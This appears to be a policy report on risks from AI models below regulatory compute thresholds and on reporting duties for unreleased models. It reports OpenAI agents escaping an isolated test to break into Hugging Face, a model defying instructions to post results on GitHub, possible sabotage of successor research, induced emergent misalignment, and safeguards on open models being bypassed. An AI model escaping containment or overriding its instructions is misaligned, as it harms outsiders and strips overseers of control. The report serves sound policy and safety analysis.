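Training compute probably matters less here than product design, including how the chatbot handles a crisis, whether it flatters the user and whether the company checks users' ages. A fairly weak model can hold a warm conversation. Puri cites an experiment in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones. But that experiment tested single messages, which differ greatly from months of conversation with a lonely teenager.

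### Fraud and disinformation

Puri's study is the most direct attempt to measure what criminals could do with small models, which he defines as having fewer than 30 billion parameters. It combines a trend in model size, a simulation of harmful campaigns, and a comparison with ordinary business computing.

To measure the trend, Puri downloaded results for over 5,000 open models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. He averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and following instructions. For each date, he took the models that had passed a given average and found the largest size among the smallest quarter of them. For an average score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year. He repeated the calculation with each benchmark separately and saw similar falls.

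Hugging Face retired the leaderboard in early 2025, and the highest average on it was 52%. Puri's result therefore describes weaker models than those now available, and the tenfold rate may not have continued. The measure also depends on which models people chose to submit, since an influx of small models would lower it even without technical progress. In addition, a tenfold fall in parameters is not the same as a tenfold fall in training compute.

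For the simulation, Puri took four real cases and estimated how much compute an AI model would need to produce the same amount of material.

| Campaign | Real case | What the model would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Ubiquiti Networks, 2015, with losses of over $46 million | About 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees over two weeks |
| Disinformation | Automated accounts posting about the Brexit referendum | About 65,000 posts over two weeks |
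| Fake nudes | DeepNude, 2019 | About 100,000 images |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone scams reported in a 2023 survey | Live replies in a cloned voice |

Puri measured the computing that each step takes on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip first sold in 2017. He varied the model's size, the length of the texts and the quality of the images to get a range for each campaign. He raised the top of each range tenfold to allow for steps he had left out, and lowered the bottom tenfold because the models can run more efficiently than they did in his simulations. Most of each range was within the capacity of a single V100 or of the chip in a high-end Apple desktop computer. Ten V100s would have more capacity than his highest estimates required, and a buyer could get them second-hand for thousands of dollars.

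A rough calculation supports him. A model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token it generates, so a model with 30 billion parameters would need 6 × 10^17 FLOP to write a disinformation campaign of 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each. One V100 performs about 1.4 × 10^13 standard-precision operations a second, so it would finish in 12 hours at full speed. At a tenth of that speed it would take five days, well within the campaign's two weeks.

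The simulation shows only that such a criminal would have enough computing power for the campaign, not that the campaign would work. Puri assumes that a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters can write convincing enough material, which he acknowledges nobody has fully proven. In support, he cites experiments in which people picked out fake faces and voices made by very small models only about 60% of the time, close to chance. His evidence on fraudulent emails comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5, a much larger model, but he argues that open models of about 32 billion parameters have since overtaken it in a popular ranking.

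The real cases also leave the marginal risk from language models uncertain. The attackers in the Ubiquiti fraud succeeded in 2015, before language models could write a plausible email, and simple bots posted the Brexit messages. A language model would make such a campaign cheaper and its messages more varied, but how much more money or influence the criminals would gain is unknown. Puri writes that the Brexit posts are thought to have influenced the vote, but a count of posts doesn't measure how many people changed their minds.

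Records of actual fraud don't show how much harm models below the threshold do because, as Puri notes, reports seldom disclose which models the attackers used. He reports that American businesses lost $2.9 billion to email fraud in 2023, and that a quarter of adults in one survey had experienced an AI voice scam or knew someone who had. Far fewer than a quarter were victims themselves, since the figure includes people who only knew a victim.

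Puri concludes that governments could not stop these campaigns by tightening limits on computing power without also stopping legitimate users. He estimates that each of five ordinary tasks needs more computing power than any of the campaigns.

| Ordinary task | Puri's estimate, in trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10 to 100 |
| Screening a day of email for 1,000 staff | 100 to 1,000 |
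| Recognising objects for four hours of self-driving | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a recommendation engine once | 1 million to 10 million |

Puri's own settings don't fully support this. With them, the 2 × N rule gives between 10,000 and 600,000 trillion operations for the disinformation campaign, far more than for the call centre or the email filter. Some of his estimates for ordinary tasks may also be too low. For the email filter, he multiplies 1,000 employees by 100 emails and 100 tokens and gets 800,000 tokens instead of 10 million. Only training a recommendation engine clearly needs more operations than the top of the campaign's range.

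Puri's practical conclusion still holds after the correction, because it requires only that some harmful and legitimate uses need similar amounts of compute. If a fraud campaign and a biology laboratory do, no limit on compute can stop the campaign without also stopping the laboratory. His comparison concerns the compute used to run models, so it is little help in deciding where to set a threshold for training. But a training threshold low enough to cover every model he considers would have a similar problem, because it would also apply to thousands of harmless models.

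### Finding flaws in software

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The security company AISLE then tested whether cheaper models could do some of the same work. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort isolated the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased and asked eight models to assess it.

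All eight models identified a serious 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest was OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b, which uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and costs $0.11 per million tokens. DeepSeek R1, another of the eight, is not small in the usual sense, with 671 billion parameters in total. A subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, was much harder for the models. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained it completely, Moonshot's Kimi K2 partly explained it, and one model classified the code as sound.

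Fort acknowledges that the models had a lot of help. They saw only the faulty function, often with a hint about what to look for, while Mythos had searched whole programs. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran a harder test in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave three leading closed models and two that it classes as open-source the entire file containing each flaw, with eight attempts per model. None correctly identified either flaw.

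The models did better when Semgrep showed them only the faulty function. Two of the closed models explained the main part of the FreeBSD flaw in all eight attempts, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six. DeepSeek R1 did much worse. Because the larger closed models also failed on whole files, the experiment is better evidence of how hard it is to search a large amount of code than of the effect of model size.

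AISLE replied with a program that divides up the code and passes it to a model piece by piece. *System Over Model* reports that this program found the FreeBSD flaw repeatedly without anyone choosing the code by hand, even with a model using 3.6 billion parameters per token. The program also found new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. So ordinary software could supply part of the missing skill.

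False alarms are a more persistent problem. Two days after publishing, Fort gave six of the models a corrected version of the FreeBSD function, three times each. Only GPT-OSS-120b recognised every time that the code was safe, and three of the others reported a flaw every time. An independent researcher, clearbluejar, had similar trouble with AISLE's system. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar reports that two open-weight models searched about 50 files and that the real flaw appeared among many false ones.

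Defenders must check false alarms at scale, because the volunteers who maintain software have little time for bad reports. An attacker also wastes effort on false alarms, but needs only one real flaw.

AISLE's test also leaves out the hardest step, which is building and running an attack. Fort asked the models to reason about how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Several gave plausible answers, but no model thought of the method that Mythos had used to get around a key obstacle. AISLE sells a security system that works with many different models, so it has a commercial interest in the view that the system matters more than the model.

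### Carrying out cyberattacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on carrying out cyberattacks from start to finish. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

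AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as analysing an unfamiliar program. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading model even when it came out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro therefore lags the best closed models by more than seven months on long attacks.

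The open-weight models were also cheaper. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Safeguards rarely interfered. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but AISI easily overcame the refusals.

AISI cautions that success on the simulated network doesn't mean success against a well-protected company, because the network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the test may slightly understate their ability. It warned that its result doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

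A later test suggests that this jump widened the gap, at least on the most dangerous work. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. On average, K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the leading models did so for 20 flaws on average. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so a member of the public would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

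Neither assessment reports training compute, so their findings about what open-weight models can do are only indirect evidence of what models below a threshold can do. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training compute is just under the EU's upper threshold and about a tenth of the state threshold. It is less clear where GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 fall relative to these thresholds.

DeepSeek's results give one reason why smaller models do well on some cyber tasks and badly on others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, finds that V4-Flash has considerably less world knowledge than the larger V4-Pro and attributes this to its having fewer parameters. Yet V4-Flash beat the previous best open-weight model on coding and mathematical reasoning. A small model that reasons well can use tools to look up some of the facts it lacks, so testing it without tools may underestimate its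 abilities.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) demonstrated on an isolated test network that a small open-weight model can drive a self-spreading program without human direction (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, preprint now under peer review). There is no comparable evidence that criminals have done this.

### Biology

Two kinds of model matter for biological risk. Language models can explain published science to people who lack training. Specialised biological models work on data such as protein or genetic sequences, and mostly help people who already have some expertise.

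Specialised models are all, or nearly all, below the thresholds. Epoch AI searched in mid-2025 and found no publicly disclosed biology models above 10^25 FLOP. Developers typically publish these models' parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). The models have many good uses, including designing medicines, and most have no obvious connection to weapons.

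Some developers try to make these models safer by leaving hazardous data out of the training set. The study on protein models found that further training on the missing data could restore almost all of the lost performance. The compute needed rose with the size of the model, so filtering protects the smallest models least, although these are also likely to be the least capable. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes how researchers undid the filtering of a leading genetic model in the same way.

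The review also points out that developers and governments have not agreed on which abilities of biological models create the greatest risk. This makes the test results hard to interpret. A model may get better at predicting how a protein behaves without making a weapon easier to build, and experts have no agreed standard for telling when an improvement does make a weapon easier to build.

The best recent evidence on language models comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which gave people without expertise access to language models for biology tasks on a computer. The models raised their scores substantially, often to expert level or above, and safeguards did little to prevent this. But the participants did no laboratory work. Handling living material takes practical skill that written advice may not supply, so the study doesn't show how far its results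 apply in a laboratory.

Size may matter more for biology than for coding, because biology depends so much on factual knowledge, and V4-Flash had less of that than its larger counterpart. If so, the smallest language models would give a beginner less help. This protection may not last, since developers keep fitting more ability into less compute and a model with a search tool can look things up. Concern about smaller language models in biology is thus mainly an extrapolation from the fact that large models help beginners with computer-based tasks and smaller models tend to catch up.

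### Misaligned behaviour in small models

A model is misaligned if it tends to act against its developers' or users' intentions. In 2025, researchers discovered that fine-tuning can cause this by accident. When they fine-tuned a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, it also began to give hostile or harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

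Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, showed that fine-tuning on harmful advice about one subject can make even very small models give misaligned answers on others. They fine-tuned models from three families on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to do dangerous sports, then asked open-ended questions on other subjects and had another model grade the answers. Some of the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time while remaining almost always coherent. The effect appeared in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had relied on open models with 32 billion.

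The experiment shows that small models can become misaligned, but not that they usually are, because the researchers deliberately chose harmful training data. A company could do something similar by mistake, for example by fine-tuning a customer-service chatbot on poor data. The chatbot would probably give bad advice, which can hurt people but is a familiar kind of product failure. A model with 0.5 billion parameters can't carry out a long plan or resist being shut down.

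For now, misalignment in the smallest models is mainly useful as an early warning about larger ones. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a small model hundreds of times at little cost, inspect its parameters and try out remedies before turning to a large one. The warning is incomplete because some worrying behaviour, such as acting differently during a test, may need abilities that small models lack.

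This could change for models that are below the legal thresholds but much larger than 0.5 billion parameters. An open-weight model that can complete many steps of a network attack when instructed has the skills to do damage if it acts against instructions. No test described here shows such a model doing so on its own initiative, but a model that was both capable and misaligned would be dangerous however much compute was used to train it.

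### Whether anyone can undo the harm

When a closed model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can add safeguards, block users or withdraw it. A developer that publishes a model's parameters mostly loses these options. AISI describes the loss as permanent, because people can copy and share the model and run it where nobody can monitor them. *The International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so the main concern is determined attackers.

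The damage also varies in how far it can be reversed. A bank can sometimes recover stolen money, and a company can repair its software after an attack. Nobody can reliably remove every copy of an image from the internet, and an outbreak of disease could not be reversed. Unless otherwise noted, the table rates the evidence for models below the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

| Harm | Strength of evidence | Does model size matter? | Can anyone undo the harm? |
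|---|---|---|---|
| Fake sexual imagery | Strong: the harm is happening, though records rarely name the model | Little; image generators need little compute | Rarely; copies of images and models persist |
| Harm from companion chatbots | Moderate: lawsuits and signs of distress, but cause is hard to prove; the best-known case involves a model above the EU threshold and below the state one | Probably less than product design | A company can change or withdraw its chatbot; a death is irreversible |
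| Fraud and disinformation | Moderate: the harm is real, but the share due to small models is unknown | Little for cost and volume; unclear for success | Partly; victims may recover some money |
| Finding software flaws | Moderate: shown in tests, with much help and many false alarms | Somewhat; good supporting software narrows the gap | Often, if maintainers repair the flaw before an attack |
| Carrying out cyberattacks | Moderate in tests without defenders; no clear record of real attacks | Yes; the leading closed models are well ahead | Partly; systems are repairable, but stolen data stays stolen |
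| Help with biological weapons | Weak: computer-based tests and extrapolation | Probably for language models; less clear for specialised ones | No, if a disease spreads |
| Misaligned behaviour | Strong that researchers can induce it; weak that it causes serious harm | Yes; the danger grows with ability | Usually for a closed model; not for every copy of an open-weight one |

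## What should governments know about models that are never released?

A developer has more control over a model it has never released than over one that outsiders use. Even so, OpenAI models undergoing an internal test broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Under current law, governments learn a little about the largest unreleased models and almost nothing about small ones.

### Why developers keep models to themselves

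Some models are only temporarily unreleased. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. It also cites a METR estimate that in February and March 2026 the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

Companies use other models internally for ordinary work, such as legal or personnel tasks and, increasingly, building their next model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the share of computing power OpenAI uses to write internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months.

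Researchers also train models that they never intend to release. Some are "model organisms", which researchers deliberately make unsafe. For example, they may give a model a hidden goal and then check whether an audit can find it. Others are simplified so that their internal calculations are easier to follow. OpenAI trained some that resemble its old GPT-2, but forced most of their parameters to zero.

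A developer may also hold a model back because it seems dangerous. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had pulled back an unreleased model over safety concerns. In one incident, the model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted the results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code.

### How an unreleased model can harm outsiders

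Companies in many industries test unreleased products, usually without endangering anyone else. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that AI is more like a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't on board.

An unreleased model can reach outside systems by itself, as OpenAI's did. An employee could also misuse it, or a thief could steal it. Researchers often test models without the safeguards planned for the public version, so a model may be more dangerous before release than after. A model that helps build its successor could also sabotage the work by hiding inconvenient results or steering researchers in the wrong direction. Transformer raises sabotage only as a possibility, but the GitHub incident and the break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, both happened.

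In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was testing the cyberattack abilities of its AI agents, programs in which a model acts over many steps with little supervision. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and on a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and put the agents in an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to do better on the test. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed its models' part in it on July 21. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later finding that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

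### Did state law require OpenAI to report the breach?

California's act was in force in July 2026, but New York's and Illinois's were not. All three define a critical safety incident the same way, using four categories, three of which require actual harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concludes that the acts arguably do not require a report of a breach like this one.

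The first category applies when death or bodily injury results from unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or from their modification or theft. In this case a model gained access to someone else's systems, and nobody was hurt.

The second is harm from a catastrophic risk. California's act, as AGORA reproduces it, defines this as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, including carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control. The breach was arguably the right kind of event, but it caused far too little damage to meet the definition.

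The third category is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. Many people would say that OpenAI lost control of its agents, but again nobody was injured. The first category also requires death or bodily injury, so if a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under that category.

The fourth category, deception, doesn't require harm. It applies only if an incident meets three conditions at once:

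- **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every means available, and the public accounts that Arnold and Llerena had in July didn't show whether the agents tried to hide what they were doing.
- **This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, and as far as they know it did not plan for an attack on a real company.
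- **The incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest condition to meet, because the breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, and was a long way from a disaster on the scale the acts describe.

Their reading of the third condition is open to challenge, because the condition concerns the risk that an incident reveals, and an incident that does little damage can reveal a large risk. If a model can escape from isolation and attack a company unrelated to the test, a regulator could reasonably conclude that a catastrophic attack has become more likely. But a developer that preferred not to report the incident would also have a reasonable argument.

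Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a developer has to answer these questions before it knows whether to report. Often only an investigation could answer them, and the report is meant to start that investigation.

A report would also contain little. California asks only for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. To judge the Hugging Face breach, a government would need to know how secure the test environment was, how the agents differed from the public version, what instructions they had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of model theft and loss of control, even when they cause no harm, and of events that reveal unexpected abilities or security failures. They would also let the responsible agency write detailed rules and investigate.

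A company that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it under federal cybersecurity disclosure rules or state data-breach laws. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and that every state requires notice of certain leaks of personal data.

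### What the state laws require on internal use

A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It must do this every three months unless it gives the office written notice of another reasonable schedule. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, New York's act also sets a three-month default, but the state must agree to any other schedule.

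Both states keep the summaries confidential by exempting them from public records requests and limiting which officials can read them. New York's office may share them with other government bodies. California's act expressly allows its officials to share incident and whistleblower reports, but the clause does not mention internal-use summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing, because these summaries may be the most likely source of information that matters to national security, and the federal government is better placed than a state to act on it.

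The acts also define release narrowly. In California, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company can therefore give an unreleased model to outside testers without having to publish a transparency report.

A regulator learns from a summary what the company thinks of its own risks. It may not learn that a new model is in training or how large it is. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists what developers could tell governments in advance, including:

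- the expected dates of the training run and the compute it will use
- a description of the training data, including whether it contains biological sequences
- the abilities the developer expects the model to have
- the location and security of the computers
- who will test the model, and how long they will have

Officials could check some of these figures against each other. Compute, the amount of data and the length of the run should roughly predict a model's ability, so officials could ask for an explanation if a developer reported a huge run but modest expectations. Belfield accepts that dates and compute can be commercially sensitive and that security details could help attackers, so he would have developers give some of the information only to governments.

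### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal models?

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply once a provider places a model on the market. Huijts, of the law firm Geradin Partners, argues that internal research models and testing before market entry are therefore generally outside the Act, so the Act may not cover incidents in controlled tests. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is exempt because it stays in-house.

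Pistillo gives the fullest argument for covering internal models, which depends on the difference between a model and a system. A system combines a model with the software and tools that let it do things, such as run code or search files. The Act applies when a provider puts a system "into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the EU. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. Companies usually need to build a model into a system to get much work out of it. So if an American developer gave its staff in Dublin an internal coding agent, the model behind the agent could come under the Act.

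Recital 97 also limits this argument. It exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission therefore treats a model as covered if the internal process is essential to such a product or service or affects people's rights in the EU. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that the Commission's guidelines list such internal use as an example of placing a model on the market. A model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot might well be essential to that product, but one that sorts internal email probably isn't.

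A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. For general-purpose models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market, so a court could decide that the Act does not cover internal use. Pistillo himself calls the question open. He points out that under this narrow reading the Act would, oddly, still apply to internal systems built on specialised models but not to those built on the more capable general ones.

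Two exemptions for research narrow the Act further. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research and development. The Act doesn't define scientific research, but Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. To distinguish the two, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exemption would cover small-scale laboratory work with no product in view, such as model organisms and research into how models work internally, but not a project to make better use of the company's chips. He acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect, because the Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale and a discovery made in pure research may end up in the next commercial model.

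Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reads this exemption as ending when the company starts to use the system internally. An accident during a test of a new model is therefore harder to bring under the Act than one during everyday internal use. However, if the developer intends to sell the model, the Code of Practice asks it to assess risks throughout development.

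The Act's own definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law (as quoted by DLA Piper, 2025). The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) considers the Hugging Face breach reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed the breach to the AI Office. This was probably an easier case than one involving only an internal research model, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already public.

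### Does the case extend to small unpublished models?

Arnold and Llerena want governments to see the most capable nonpublic models. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise argues that safeguards must address risky uses of advanced models out of public view. One of Arnold and Llerena's main reasons is that officials cannot prepare for abilities they don't know exist. This reason does not apply to models weaker than those already on sale.

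A small model can also be a concern if its developer keeps it in-house, because only the developer's own staff look for its faults. Customers, academics and security companies start to find faults once a model is released. A small, specialised biology model may be ahead of anything public in its field. A deliberately unsafe research model may be risky whatever its size, if it has the skills to act on its bad tendencies. For example, researchers could fine-tune a deceptive version of an open-weight model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which can complete parts of a simulated network attack and is probably below every threshold discussed here.

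Such a model might also be exempt in Europe, since Pistillo counts model organisms among the most likely examples of scientific research. He suggests the law may be less strict about scientific research because controlled conditions limit the damage from an accident. The Hugging Face breach happened in conditions that OpenAI believed it controlled. It would make sense to end an exemption based on containment when the containment fails.

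The arguments against a general duty are stronger. Each repetition of an experiment on a small model may produce another model, so one university group could file more reports in a month than all the frontier developers combined. Most of these models have only a handful of users, and many are academic. New York's act already exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic AI research.

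Most small unpublished models are also weaker than models that anyone can download. A thief would gain nothing from stealing one, and a malicious employee could do more harm with a downloaded model, so these models add almost no risk.

Belfield's argument about cost also does not apply to small models. He expects reporting to add little burden because a company planning a frontier run already has the information, and writing it down costs a small fraction of what the run does. A student who trains a small model in an afternoon might spend more time filling in the form than training the model.

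Even if Pistillo is right about the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP would normally be in the lower tier, where developers do not have to report incidents.

### What could trigger a report?

If governments don't want a report on every unreleased model, they need a rule that selects the few that matter. They could base it on the model's abilities, its access to outside systems, or an actual incident.

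| Trigger | Would it have covered OpenAI's unreleased model before the breach? | Small unpublished models it would cover | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is more capable than public ones | Yes | Few, mostly specialised | The developer has to test the model first |
| The model has access to outside systems | Probably not, because OpenAI meant to isolate it | Very many, including ordinary office agents | Does not cover a model that escapes |
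| An incident has occurred | No, only afterwards | Only those involved in an incident | The report comes late, and only if the developer notices |

A capability trigger fits the idea of marginal risk because it selects models that can do something nobody outside the developer can yet do. How many companies would have to report depends heavily on which public models serve as the comparison. If developers had to report any model better than the best one on sale, the rule would only ever cover a few leading companies and makers of specialised models. If the comparison were the best downloadable model, which is some six to eight months behind, it would cover many more.

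For small general models, either version would require few reports but a lot of testing, since a developer can't be sure its model is unremarkable without measuring it. A regulator could reduce this work by limiting the trigger to dangerous fields such as cyberattacks and biology, and by presuming that a small general model is below the threshold unless its developer has reason to think otherwise. In biology, experts would first have to agree on which abilities matter.

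**Access.** Access that lets a model use the internet, run code on other computers or control laboratory equipment works better as a second condition for reporting than as the only one. For example, it could apply to a deliberately unsafe model that researchers connect to an outside network. A developer usually knows without testing whether its model has such access. But office assistants and coding agents routinely have it, so a rule based on access alone would produce a large number of reports about harmless tools. That rule would also have missed the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI had not given its agents internet access.

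A duty to report incidents would place almost no burden on a small developer until something went wrong, and it could apply to models of any size. It would need a simpler definition of an incident than the states use. The duty could, for example, apply whenever a model gains access that its developer did not authorise, or acts on an outsider's system without permission, whether or not anyone is harmed. Both incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July would have met that definition.

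Incident reports arrive only after someone has been harmed. This is acceptable for most small unpublished models, because the harm they can do is limited. It is less acceptable for specialised biology models, whose first incident could do irreversible harm, so a rule triggered by a model's capabilities in a few dangerous fields is worth the extra testing.

### Rules that discourage developers from looking

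If a developer has to report only what its risk assessments find, it has a reason to do fewer of them, or to do them badly. California's rule is open to this problem because it requires a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework that covers internal use, so it can't avoid the subject altogether, but it decides how thorough its assessments are.

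Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for the assessments, so that a company could not shorten its reports by investigating less. They also favour reports at regular intervals, with fast notice only for the most severe incidents. Evaluation organisations such as METR have argued that periodic reports save time and remove the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release. A regular schedule also suits a model that will never be released better, because it has no launch date. Governments could also let companies combine and anonymise their reports, so that those looking hard for problems don't attract all the criticism.

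An incident rule has a similar weakness, because the reporting deadline may never start for a laboratory that doesn't check what its agents are doing. California's deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and New York's from the time the developer determines that one has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe so. Full risk assessments would be too much to ask of a small laboratory, but it could keep records of what its agents do on a network and examine them when an outsider reports an intrusion.

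## How would a regulator find and test smaller models?

By early 2027, developers will probably have trained about 30 models with more than 10^26 FLOP, few enough for a small office to follow each one. The largest public hosting site, Hugging Face, holds almost three million models, and nobody knows how many of them are dangerous. To oversee smaller models, a regulator would have to learn that a model exists, find out who is responsible for it, decide whether it needs testing, test it, and retest it when someone changes it. Lowering the compute threshold makes each step harder because it brings in many more models.

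### How many models there are at each threshold

The best public counts come from Epoch AI. The first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts 30 such models by early 2027, with low and high scenarios of 10 and 80, and about 60 to 500 by 2030. The near-term forecast depends mostly on how many developers can afford training runs close to the largest ones.

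By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that were probably below that threshold but possibly above it. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) found 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 86 that might be. Fourteen months later, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. If that count is comparable to the earlier total of 167, the number nearly doubled in that time, and the same growth would bring it to about 750 by late 2026.

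The best available count of models of every size is the total on Hugging Face. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own mid-year report, gives 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, up from 2.43 million in January. That is an increase of about 2,500 a day.

| Models covered | Latest count | Growth or forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | About 10 by the start of 2026 (forecast) | About 30 by the start of 2027, more than 200 by 2030 |
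| Above 10^25 FLOP | 33 in mid-2025, and 22 uncertain | 165 by the end of 2028 (median forecast) |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | At least 324 in May 2025 | Nearly doubled in the previous 14 months |
| Every public model on Hugging Face | 2.96 million in August 2026 | About 2,500 more each day |

These counts all exclude unpublished models. Epoch AI also leaves out fine-tuned versions, so it counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model. A Hugging Face repository, by contrast, may contain only a copy of someone else's model in a different file format.

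### Learning that a model exists

Epoch AI's searches show how much an outsider can find without legal powers. Rahman and colleagues checked benchmark leaderboards, searched Hugging Face for models with at least a billion parameters and more than 100 downloads, and read the first 100 search results for AI keywords in 15 languages besides English. They found many models they had never heard of through the Chinese search engine Baidu. But they often couldn't tell whether a company selling an AI product had trained its own model or was using someone else's, and they had no way to find models that developers had never announced.

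A regulator that has found a model still needs to know how much compute was used to train it. When a developer doesn't publish enough detail, Epoch AI estimates the figure from the model's benchmark scores. On models whose compute was already known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's upper threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Epoch AI rated only 9 of its 33 estimates above that threshold as high-precision.

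A regulator with legal powers could instead ask the people who have the information. Developers know what they have trained, cloud providers know who has rented large numbers of chips, and hosting sites know who has uploaded a model and how often people have downloaded it.

### Registration by developers

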